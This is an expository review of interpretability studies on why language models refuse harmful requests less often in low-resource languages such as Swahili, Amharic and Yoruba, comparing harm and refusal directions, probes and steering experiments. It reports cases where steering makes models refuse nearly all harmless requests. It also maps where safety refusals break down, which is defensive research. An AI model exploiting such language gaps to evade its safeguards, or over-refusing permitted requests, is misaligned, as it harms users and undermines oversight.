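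The directions that Wang and colleagues used make this difficult to rule out because they mix harm with the decision to refuse. They also reflect the wording of refusals, since the team chose them by their effect on refusal openers. Researchers also disagree on what to call such a direction. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses the same kind of difference and calls it a harmfulness direction.

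A smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the decision to refuse. They compared harmful requests that a model had refused with harmful requests that it had answered. Shifting the model's activations on the answered requests towards those on the refused ones cut compliance from 100% to between 0% and 25%, depending on the model and language. However, the model may still have represented the answered requests as less harmful, and some groups were tiny. Gemma, for example, had answered only about 8 of the 572 German requests.

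In English examples, adding the difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests can also change how it words its refusals. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, added this difference, called a direction, to Gemma 2 9B's internal activity while it answered ten requests for things like its hidden instructions. The model already declined these, usually by talking about being a language model. With the direction added, it still mostly declined, but phrases about harm and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 for random directions of the same size. In one answer, the model said it would not assist with illegal activities, although the user had only asked for its safety guidelines.

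*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions in a model's internal activity for 11 types of refusal, including safety refusals and admissions that the model lacks an ability. The directions differ geometrically, but adding any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affects the style of the refusal.

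### The language of the added refusals

If adding an English direction makes a model refuse a Yoruba request, the language of the refusal is evidence of what the direction does. A refusal in English would suggest that it brings English wording with it, while one in Yoruba would suggest that it triggers something the model can express in either language.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ivanova reports which language the added refusals were in. Wang and colleagues classified English translations of the answers, so their classifications can't distinguish refusals in different languages.

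They do print some of Gemma's ordinary refusals, all to the request for a campaign mocking overweight people. In 11 languages, Gemma refused in the language of the request and explained what was wrong with mocking people's bodies. But in every language except German, the printed excerpt also contains some version of "My purpose is to help people" or "My purpose is to be a helpful assistant". These refusals seem to combine an explanation written for the request with a translated stock sentence. Because the examples cover only one request, we can't check whether the sentence also appears when Gemma refuses other kinds of harmful requests.

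A small study by one researcher, *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026), offers a little evidence on inducing refusals. Faruna added an English refusal direction while four models answered requests in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. One annotator read 128 of the answers. In Llama 3.1 70B, 92% of the supposed refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were genuine. In the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, most of the supposed refusals were language deflections.

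Faruna describes the larger model's refusals as "language-appropriate" but doesn't report how many were in the user's language. When the smaller models deflected, the added direction apparently made them decline, and they then gave a reason unrelated to harm. This is more consistent with a general push to decline than with the models newly recognising a danger.

Adding the direction also made some models refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. Llama 3 8B refused 96% to 100% of harmless requests, depending on the language. Mistral 7B was much more selective in Igala, where its refusals of harmful requests rose by 75 percentage points and it refused only 6% of harmless ones. Faruna did not measure refusals of harmless requests in the 70B model, so its near-perfect gains in the four languages could partly come from refusing everything.

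Some of Faruna's figures can't be right. For Llama 3 8B in Igbo, a starting refusal rate of 30% and a gain of 80 points add up to 110%. Faruna also reports that the English direction reduced refusals in Arabic in every model, but one table shows an increase. Wang and colleagues found that directions transferred well to Arabic, so the claim that Arabic is an exception needs an independent test.

### Separating harm from refusal

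To find out whether a direction represents harm or refusal, researchers need harmful requests that a model answers or harmless requests that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both kinds in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They examined activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the whole input, after the markers that the chat format adds. At each point, they located the cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and the cluster of harmless requests that it answered, then checked which cluster the misjudged requests were closer to.

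| Type of request | At the end of the request | At the end of the whole input |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless, but refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model then refused. A few tokens later, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. The researchers therefore computed a harm direction at the earlier point and a refusal direction at the later one. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, so they were nearly perpendicular.

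Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not show that the two directions play different roles. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed their main test so that a refusal-like answer meant the request was harmless. They followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harm direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it as "No".

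The change to "Certainly" is strong evidence that the harm direction affects how the model judges the request, since a mere push to refuse would be unlikely to produce a word that usually begins a helpful answer. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because "No" is both the correct answer for a cake and a natural word for refusing. When the request was about making a bomb, the model at first answered "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". The direction probably made negative answers more likely whatever the question, rather than making the model see bomb-making as harmless.

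*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) repeats the main test with newer models. Adding a harm direction reversed a minority of answers, 33% for Qwen2.5 14B and 23% for Llama 3.1 8B. In gpt-oss, the harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.16.

Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its harm signal. This result makes it more plausible that the RefusEU models could still detect harm after other developers had disabled their refusals, although those developers used a different method.

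The separation between harm and refusal affects how to interpret the shared directions. Wang and colleagues computed theirs from tokens after the request, roughly where Zhao and colleagues found that the model represents refusal rather than harm. Wang and colleagues also describe their own analysis as downstream of the point where the model identifies harm. The model may therefore refuse in the same way across languages without recognising harmful requests equally well in each.

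The harm and refusal signals are not cleanly separate everywhere, though. *HARC* (2026) finds that their directions in Llama 3.1 8B are close together in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. The refusal directions that Wang and colleagues compared in that model agreed best around layer 12 of 32, so they may well represent harm too. In another multilingual model, however, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that the harm direction is almost at right angles to the late change in activity that accompanies a refusal.

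The results for Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik therefore have two possible explanations. If the English direction mainly pushes the model to refuse, adding it bypasses the model's judgment, and the model may never have recognised the harm in those languages. If the direction also represents harmfulness, adding it may strengthen a recognition of harm that was too weak to cause refusal. Refusal rates can't distinguish these explanations, because the model refuses more often in both cases.

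## Whether models recognise harm in other languages

Wang and colleagues suggested that models refuse less in some languages because the models' activations for harmful and harmless requests are too close together. Ivanova measured how well the two groups separate in Qwen2.5 14B with the silhouette score, which compares each request's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. Tight groups that are far apart score close to 1, and overlapping groups score close to 0. English scored 0.36, Belarusian 0.17, Yoruba 0.09, Tajik 0.07 and Bashkir 0.05. Ranking the languages by the model's refusal rate gives nearly the same order.

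A model may still recognise harm in a language with a low silhouette score. The score depends on thousands of dimensions, many of which probably reflect topic, length or wording. Harmful and harmless requests could differ reliably along one direction and overlap in all the others. Even English scored well below 1, although the model refuses 95% of harmful requests in English.

### A harm signal where models rarely refuse

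In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (June 2026), Aziz, Hanif and Koto looked for such a direction. They extended Wang and colleagues' translated requests to 23 languages and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Ten languages with more than 1% counted as high-resource, six with less than 0.1% counted as low-resource, and seven fell in between. On average, three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the low-resource languages.

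The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives the percentages of harmful and of harmless requests that each model refused in some of the languages.

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B: harmful | Qwen2.5 7B: harmless | Gemma 2 9B: harmful | Gemma 2 9B: harmless | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5 | 0.4 | 97.9 | 2.0 | 92.7 | 0.4 |
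| Japanese | 80.8 | 0.8 | 89.7 | 2.4 | 57.0 | 0.6 |
| Swahili | 22.9 | 9.0 | 86.2 | 1.0 | 38.6 | 0.8 |
| Burmese | 29.5 | 8.4 | 54.9 | 3.8 | 40.2 | 8.0 |
| Amharic | 4.4 | 5.4 | 72.7 | 14.4 | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| Yoruba | 43.5 | 39.8 | 66.6 | 30.4 | 20.8 | 9.8 |

In Amharic and Yoruba, Qwen refuses harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same rate. Gemma, by contrast, refuses harmful requests in Swahili nearly as reliably as in Japanese.

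GPT-4o-mini classified the answers as refusals or non-refusals. People checked 600 of its labels in the six low-resource languages, using English translations, and agreed with 92.5% of them (kappa 0.79). Agreement was lowest in Burmese, at 88%, and highest in Swahili, at 97%. GPT-4o-mini counted 146 refusals and the human readers 127, so the true refusal rates in these languages are probably a little lower than reported. The check did not include any high-resource languages, so it can't show whether the reported gap between the two groups is too large or too small. GPT-4o-mini was also told to count garbled answers as non-refusals, so some of the shortfall in refusals comes from models failing to write coherently in the language.

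Aziz and colleagues then computed a harm direction from all ten high-resource languages, at the layer where removing it reduced refusals most. They scored each request by its position along this direction. In most of the 23 languages, the scores ranked harmful requests above harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.85, and even the lowest figures were far above chance. AUROC was high even in some languages where the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests. The AUROC figures do not depend on the judge, because they use only the requests and their original labels.

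The paper's title says that the models represent the harm and fail to act on it, but the conclusion is only that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures.

### Lower scores and the threshold for refusal

A model can separate harmful from harmless requests and still refuse none of them if all their scores fall below its refusal threshold. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5.5. In English, three harmful requests score 7, 9 and 10 and three harmless ones score 1, 2 and 4, so the model gets all six right. In Amharic, the same harmful requests score 3, 4 and 5 and the harmless ones score −1, 0 and 2, so it refuses nothing. The AUROC is 1 in both languages because every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 for Amharic would make the model refuse only the harmful requests.

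Real scores overlap more, but Aziz and colleagues found this kind of shift in all three models, with harmful requests scoring lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Adding the harm direction to the activations restored many refusals, and languages with less text needed a larger addition. That fits the explanation, although adding enough of such a direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

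If the threshold is the problem, a few examples should be enough to reset it. One or two harmful and harmless examples in a language often made a classifier based on the direction noticeably more accurate in that language. Aziz and colleagues then built a slightly larger classifier and connected it to the model. When the classifier labels a request harmful, the system adds the harm direction; otherwise, it removes that direction. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model refused harmful requests than harmless ones, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

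| Model | Unmodified | Classifier trained on high-resource languages | Same, plus 64 examples in the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Llama is the best evidence for a shifted threshold, because the classifier made Llama worse until the classifier had examples in the language itself. The improvements show only that the activations contain enough information for a classifier to use. They don't show that the models had recognised the harm and failed to refuse, because the classifier makes the decision for the model and then pushes the model towards it.

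Adding the direction did not always produce a refusal. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68% of the harmful requests that still got no refusal, compared with 6% in Gemma. In Amharic, an extreme case, the classifier correctly labelled 84% of the harmful requests, but 52% of all the harmful requests got the added direction and were still not refused. Some of those answers may have been garbled. If they were not, Qwen's problem in Amharic goes beyond a badly placed threshold.

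### Alarming words and harmless requests that contain them

The harmless requests in all these tests came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Aziz and colleagues also tried two sets of harmful requests that native speakers had translated, edited or written, but again paired them with everyday harmless requests. On the set covering Indonesian and related languages, the classifiers did worst on privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots. Such requests contain fewer alarming words than requests about weapons, so the classifiers may depend partly on those words.

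In English experiments, wording alone distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones almost as well as models' activations did. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) trained two classifiers that used only how often words or short strings of letters occur. They separated AdvBench's harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.987. Probes on the activations of five models scored 0.996 to 0.999.

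Schwarz then tested the same classifiers and probes on 70 matched pairs, each containing a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic in similar wording. The word and letter classifiers fell to between 0.535 and 0.567, close to guessing, and the probes fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. The probes therefore detect something beyond the words, but much less than the first test suggested. At thresholds set on the easier data, the probes also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in the pairs. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem, with probes flagging 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

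A model's reaction to an alarming word can carry over to the word's translation. A probe that detects little besides this reaction could therefore also do very well in Swahili, as long as the harmless requests are everyday ones.

### An English probe in nine other languages

Balani and Panda (2026) made this objection to Aziz and colleagues' conclusion in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* and tested it. They trained probes on English requests only and applied them to machine translations in nine languages. The easy test used harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. The hard test took both kinds from XSTest, whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones. The table gives the AUROC for two models.

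| Language | Qwen2.5 7B: easy | Qwen2.5 7B: hard | Aya Expanse 8B: easy | Aya Expanse 8B: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
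| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

The English probe worked almost as well in French and Spanish as in English, even on the hard test. In Swahili and Telugu it still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one nearly four times out of five. In Amharic it may have done no better than guessing, since the confidence interval for Qwen, 0.496 to 0.601, includes the 0.5 expected by chance.

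Balani and Panda conclude that models represent harm less well in languages with less training text, so the threshold is only part of the problem. The results clearly show that a near-perfect score on the easy test doesn't guarantee a good score on the hard one. It is less clear that the harmless requests caused the whole drop in score.

### Other differences between the easy and hard tests

Balani and Panda wrongly describe the 200 harmful requests in their hard test as safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe requests and then edited them slightly to make 200 unsafe ones, changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person", for example. The mistake is probably only in the description, because the numbers in the two papers match and a probe could hardly separate two groups of safe requests with an AUROC of 0.997.

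A more serious problem is that the tests use different harmful requests as well as different harmless ones. Balani and Panda say the tests differ only in how surface form relates to meaning, but the easy test uses AdvBench's harmful requests and the hard test uses XSTest's. This seems to matter, because Schwarz used XSTest's 250 safe requests in the easy comparison, and English probes told them apart from AdvBench's harmful requests almost perfectly. XSTest's safe requests are therefore not especially hard for a probe by themselves. To isolate their effect, Balani and Panda would have had to use the same harmful requests in both tests.

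Balani and Panda also read Qwen at different layers in the two tests. They used whichever layer worked best in English, which was layer 13 for the easy test and layer 23 for the hard one. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, studied features of the same model's activity that predict harmful or harmless answers. Languages shared these features most in the middle layers, but the features predicted the answers best in the late ones. Some of the drop may therefore come from reading a later layer, where languages have less in common. The change of layer can't explain the whole drop, since the English probe still worked in French at layer 23. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also did not include Swahili, Telugu or Amharic.

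The probes were also trained on the English versions of the same requests they later classified in translation. With 450 requests and 3,584 dimensions, a probe can easily memorise its training examples. It would then label a French translation correctly if the activations closely resembled those of the English original, even if it had learned nothing general. The English scores come from requests held out of training, so the probes did learn something general about English requests. But the scores in other languages may partly measure how similarly the model represents a sentence and its translation, and they might be lower on new requests.

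### Translation quality, token splitting and comprehension

Bad translations could produce the same pattern. To check, Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and measured how many short strings of letters the back-translations shared with the originals. Amharic had the lowest score, at 55.5 out of 100, and without Amharic there was no significant relation between translation score and drop in AUROC. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had similar scores, between 67.6 and 68.6, but their AUROC drops in Qwen were 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019 respectively.

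This makes translation quality an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern, but measuring overlap in letters isn't suited to XSTest. Fifty of the 250 safe requests depend on a double meaning or a figure of speech, such as buying a can of "coke" or "killing time". A literal translation of "killing time" could sound violent or make no sense, while a looser one could remove the alarming word and make the request easy to recognise as safe. Either could change what the test measures while barely changing the overlap. Nobody appears to have asked native speakers which of the translated requests were still safe.

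The other control concerns how finely a model splits words. Qwen used 8.2 tokens in Telugu for each English word, 5.2 in Amharic and only 1.1 in Mandarin. Information about a request might get lost when the model has to assemble the request from many fragments. Hindi is a counterexample, though, because Qwen used 5.3 tokens per English word and the drop was only 0.069.

Balani and Panda's statistics can't separate these causes, which is unsurprising with only nine languages and three related factors. A language's resource level predicted the drop after they controlled for translation quality (partial correlation 0.70 in Qwen, p = 0.04). When they also controlled for token splitting, the correlation fell to 0.28 and was no longer significant (p = 0.47). Token splitting was not significant either after they controlled for the other two factors.

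Another, simpler possibility is that Qwen hardly understands Amharic. On a multiple-choice exam where guessing would give about 25%, Aziz and colleagues measured 26.2% for Qwen in Amharic and 26.9% in Swahili. A model that can't follow a sentence will miss the difference between safe and unsafe versions of it, but it will also miss differences unrelated to harm. However, the exam may be too hard a test of comprehension, since Gemma scored only 28.9% in Swahili and still refused 86% of harmful requests but only 1% of harmless ones.

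### The English harm direction in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a different measure in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They built LoDNA, a set of harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of English requests, then wrote a second version of each to fit local speech and culture. This avoids many of the translation problems in the other studies.

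For each language, they took the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests and calculated how much of the English difference it contained. If e is the English difference and t the one in the other language,

retained share = (e · t) / (e · e) × 100%,

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. For example, if e = (3, 4) and t = (2, −1), then e · t = 6 − 4 = 2 and e · e = 25, so the retained share is 8%. Identical differences would give 100% and perpendicular ones 0%. A negative share means that harmful requests score lower, on average, than harmless ones along the English direction.

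The table gives the retained share at layer 16 for the corrected translations, in percent.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1 | −0.6 | −7.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama | −7.4 | −1.6 | 27.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2 | 1.0 | −1.1 | 8.6 |

Eleven of the 12 figures are below 10%. The culturally adapted requests gave similar results, including 27.7% for Swahili in Llama. Oppong and colleagues take this as evidence against a concept of harm that all languages share.

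Harmful and harmless requests can still be well separated when the share is small. If harmful requests score 6 points higher than harmless ones on average in English but only 0.5 higher in Twi, the share is about 8%. A probe could still rank the Twi requests perfectly if scores within each group vary by no more than 0.1. The negative figures are harder to explain this way. All the figures also depend on which harmless requests the researchers used for the subtraction, and their description of LoDNA covers only the harmful ones.

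Oppong and colleagues calculated how likely the models were to produce standard refusal phrases in English or the user's language. They did not count refusals or harmful answers because they considered automatic judges unreliable in these languages. The average probability was about 1%, which is hard to interpret without the same figure for English because a model that is about to refuse can begin in many other ways. The probability was 3.6% in Hausa and about 0.2% in each of the other three languages, although Hausa had some of the lowest retained shares. The English signal therefore does not seem to predict which languages get more refusals.

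Native speakers also read some of the answers and found that Llama refused better in Swahili than in the other African languages, which fits its unusually high retained share. Mistral answered one harmful request in fluent, grammatical Swahili, so not all the failures come from poor language skills. But in Amharic, the models often repeated the request or produced broken script.

### Probes trained in each language

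Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, trained a separate probe for each of 18 languages instead of carrying one over from English. They took 385 harmful requests from AdvBench and used a language model to make a harmless version of each by replacing only the harmful phrase. Reviewers checked that the sentence structure and length stayed the same. The researchers then used Google Translate to translate the requests into the other languages.

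In languages from English down to Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.85 in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. In Yoruba and Zulu, they fell close to chance in the late layers. In Swahili, the probes again detected harm even though Qwen failed to refuse 96% of the harmful requests. Swahili's silhouette score was also low, which confirms that a probe can work despite a low score.

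These pairs are a harder test than everyday instructions in one respect, since a probe can't use length or sentence structure to tell them apart. But only the harmful version contains alarming words. In one pair, a letter inciting violence becomes a letter encouraging peace. A probe could separate the two by detecting those words, whatever the request as a whole means. The probes already worked in early layers, as they would if they were detecting individual words. In Balani and Panda's experiment, too, the easy test worked best in earlier layers than the hard one, as early as layer 3 in Aya.

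Ifebi and colleagues also compared the directions the probes learned. The directions for high-resource languages were 40 to 65 degrees from the English one, and those for the lowest-resource languages were 85 to 90 degrees from it. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, so the directions for the lowest-resource languages had practically nothing in common with the English one. The smaller angles are hard to interpret, because even two probes trained on different samples of English requests would probably differ somewhat.

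### Why the studies disagree

All four groups tested Swahili in a Qwen2.5 model of about 7 billion parameters, which makes it a useful case for comparing their methods.

| Study | Source of the probe or direction | Harmless requests | Layer | Result in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Ten high-resource languages | Everyday instructions | 15 | AUROC far above chance |
| Balani and Panda, easy test | English | Everyday instructions | 13 | AUROC 0.991 |
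| Balani and Panda, hard test | English | Similar wording to harmful ones | 23 | AUROC 0.786 |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Swahili | Harmful phrase replaced | All | AUROC at least 0.85 |
| Oppong and colleagues | English | Not described with the dataset | 16 | Retained share −1.1% |

The results from Ifebi and colleagues and from Balani and Panda's hard test are easy to reconcile. A probe trained in Swahili can use features that English lacks, and it also had the easier task, because the harmless requests didn't contain the alarming words. The comparison can't show which made the difference. In *The Entanglement Wall*, probes trained on matched pairs reached 0.980 to 0.995 in English, far above the probes trained on broad data. A probe can therefore miss information that is present, and a Swahili probe trained on hard pairs might do much better than 0.786. But a classifier using only word frequencies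 also reached 0.955 after training on the same pairs, so even matched pairs can contain regularities in wording that a probe can learn.

Training a harm probe on more languages does not always help. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) retrained a probe on ten languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, instead of English alone. On one set of test requests, the average AUROC across four model families fell by only 0.006.

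The disagreement between Aziz and colleagues and Oppong and colleagues is harder to resolve. Both took a direction from languages with plenty of text and applied it to others, using neighbouring layers. Oppong and colleagues found that harmful Swahili requests scored slightly lower on average than harmless ones, and a direction that gives this result is unlikely to rank harmful requests above harmless ones reliably. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the studies used different requests. AdvBench consists largely of blunt commands, while LoDNA is based on a collection of questions that models should not answer, many of them milder. The studies may also have used different tokens, depending on whether they took the final token before or after the markers that the chat format adds. Running both sets of requests through one pipeline would resolve much of the disagreement.

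### Decodable, shared and used

Some of the dispute is about what it means for a model to recognise harm. Information about harm is decodable if a probe can detect it in the model's activations, and shared with English if a probe trained on English can detect it in another language. It is used if changing it changes what the model does.

| Finding | Evidence for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
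| Decodable | Probes trained in Swahili separate harmful from harmless requests. | They may read alarming words, and the model may ignore what they read. |
| Shared with English | English probes work almost perfectly in French, fairly well in Swahili and hardly at all in Amharic on the hard test. | A word's meaning can carry over without a judgment about the request. |
| Used | Adding or removing a direction changes refusals. | The change may act on the decision to refuse and bypass the recognition of harm. |

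A probe can detect harm in a language even if its direction is far from the English one, as with the directions that Ifebi and colleagues found in different languages. A model may therefore recognise harm in Amharic even if a probe transferred from English fails there. Testing this would require a probe trained on hard pairs in Amharic, and even if that failed, the probe could be at fault.

A model can also have the same information about harm in several languages without using it to refuse. In Sarvam-30B, a model for Indian languages, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* finds nearly the same harm direction in English and the Indian languages, although such models often refuse less outside English. Aziz and colleagues make a similar argument about Swahili and Amharic, but their evidence mostly concerns the first two rows of the table. They show that removing the direction they identified stops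 refusals in high-resource languages, and that adding it produces some refusals in low-resource ones. Neither result shows what happens to the model's own weak signal when it answers a harmful Swahili request.

Ordinary refusals give some evidence that models use information about harm, even without an intervention. Gemma refused 86% of harmful requests in Swahili and only 1% of harmless ones, so it must use some information that distinguishes them. Qwen refused 23% and 9%, so it used such information much less, even though an English probe could separate the same kinds of request almost perfectly. The harmless requests were everyday instructions, so even Gemma may have been reacting only to alarming words.

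## How recognition of harm becomes a worded refusal

A model that detects harm in a Hindi request still has to turn that signal into a refusal. It could lose the signal before then, or refuse in the wrong language. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (August 2026), Kompella and Mahajan traced these later steps in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indian languages. Sarvam-30B is a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer. It is also a mixture of experts, in which each of the 19 layers except the first contains 128 small subnetworks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

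### From the harm direction to the refusal in Sarvam-30B

Kompella and Mahajan used 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. At layer 11, the harm directions from different languages were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. The language was hard to detect at that layer but became easy to detect again towards the end of the network.

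| Measure | Early layer | Layer 11 | Layer 18 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a probe identifies the language (chance is 17%) | 99.6% (layer 1) | 40% | 96% |
| Size of the difference between refusing and complying | 2.2 (layer 4) | 13.7 | 81.7 |
| Overlap of harm-related experts, English and Indian languages | – | 0.43 | 0.03 |

The second row shows the difference between activations when the model refused and when it complied. This difference grew steadily and was almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10, so the late change that produces the refusal is not a stronger version of the harm signal. Some of the growth may be unrelated to refusing, because last-layer activations are unusually large in general.

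The harm signal nevertheless affects whether the model refuses. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction once, at layer 10, the boost to refusal words vanished by the last layer. But when they added it at every generation step, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered in Indian languages (confidence interval 50% to 78%) and only 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same size restored about 13% of refusals, so general disruption explains only a small part of the effect. Adding the refusal direction instead worked in at most one of five attempts.

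This is fairly good evidence that a shared representation of harm can trigger refusals in several languages. The harmless requests closely resembled the harmful ones, so topic is an unlikely explanation, though alarming words could still contribute. The experiment is weaker evidence about wording, because the added direction also affected the model's reasoning, which may have concluded that the request was harmful before the answer began. Kompella and Mahajan don't report which language the restored refusals were in.

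Their conclusion that the safety gap between languages is not a failure to detect harm seems a little too strong, because the harm signal in the Indian languages is usable but weaker than in English. The English harm direction was about one and a half times as long as the Indian ones, so harmful and harmless requests were further apart in English. Probes for harm were also about 7 percentage points more accurate in English.

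Another possible explanation for the gap is the falling overlap between experts. For each language and layer, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use was most closely related to whether a request was harmful. To compare two languages, they divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on either. Two lists that share six experts contain 14 different experts, so their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. By the last layer, English shared at most two of its ten experts with any Indian language, about what chance would give.

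If the model uses different experts to write refusals in each language, training that strengthens the English experts may do little for refusals in Hindi. But the expert lists only show correlations, and they seem to describe how the model processes requests, not how it writes refusals. The last layers also have to prepare words in a particular language, so some separation between languages would be normal for any subject.

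The study examines only one model in depth, Sarvam-30B, which was built for these Indian languages, so the results may not hold for languages a model handles poorly. The study labelled the answers using a search for refusal phrases and using a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The two methods agreed on 38 of 39 sampled answers, but people did not check the labels at scale.

Kompella and Mahajan also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model. It complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% of those in English. The overlap between experts again peaked in the middle layers and fell to chance by the end, and late layers again contributed most to the refusal. But this version of Qwen3 doesn't write out its reasoning, so testing it can't confirm the findings about how refusals develop during generation. Kompella and Mahajan describe the perpendicular geometry as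 specific to each model.

### English in the middle layers

Sarvam-30B probably reasons mostly in English, even when it answers in an Indian language. Between 90% and 95% of the characters in its reasoning were ASCII, the set that covers English letters, digits and punctuation. This measure is indirect, because Hindi written in Latin letters would also count.

English safety vocabulary also appears inside the network. A method called the logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into words as if they came from the last layer. By layer 9, it produced words such as "unfortunately" and "harmful". "Unfortunately" could come from a stock refusal and "harmful" from a judgment about the request, so the readout fits both template transfer and concept transfer. It may also reflect the English reasoning that the model was about to write.

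The idea that models work internally in English is older than these refusal studies. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. When the model translated the French word "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers gave "flower" and only the last layers gave the Chinese word. They suggested that the middle layers represent concepts in a form closer to English words than to words in other languages, but they did not conclude that the model translates everything into English.

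Later work found that the effect depends on the model and the kind of word. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) checked whether the English equivalent of each generated word appeared in the middle layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B and 41% in the more multilingual Aya 23 35B. It often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Aya and Llama 3.1 70B it seldom appeared for prepositions and articles. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) found that models trained specifically for Japanese used a mixture of English and Japanese internally.

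The logit lens may also exaggerate the role of English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared several ways of identifying a model's internal language from the same activations. The basic logit lens gave English much more weight than did either a version trained to correct for differences between layers or a method based on where activations lie in space. The English words in Sarvam-30B's middle layers are therefore weak evidence that the model composes an English refusal and translates it.

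Interventions give better evidence about the order of events. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) copied the activation at the last token of one prompt into another, one layer at a time. In Gemma 3 4B, copying the activation at layer 16 of 34 from a prompt for an English translation could switch the output to English. This worked equally well when the activation came from an unrelated sentence, so the activation carried a preference for English but not the content.

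The content appeared one layer later. In a reading test, copying the activation for the same question from a language in which the model had answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. An activation from an unrelated question gave 26%. The final choice of a language other than English came around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in two other models. All three were base models doing ordinary tasks, so the order may differ in chat models that refuse.

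If refusals work this way, a model may refuse a German request in English because it starts with English as a default and fails to switch to German in the later layers, not because it memorised an English sentence. But such refusals should vary with the request, so a failure to switch can't by itself explain why gpt-oss-20B nearly always uses the same sentence.

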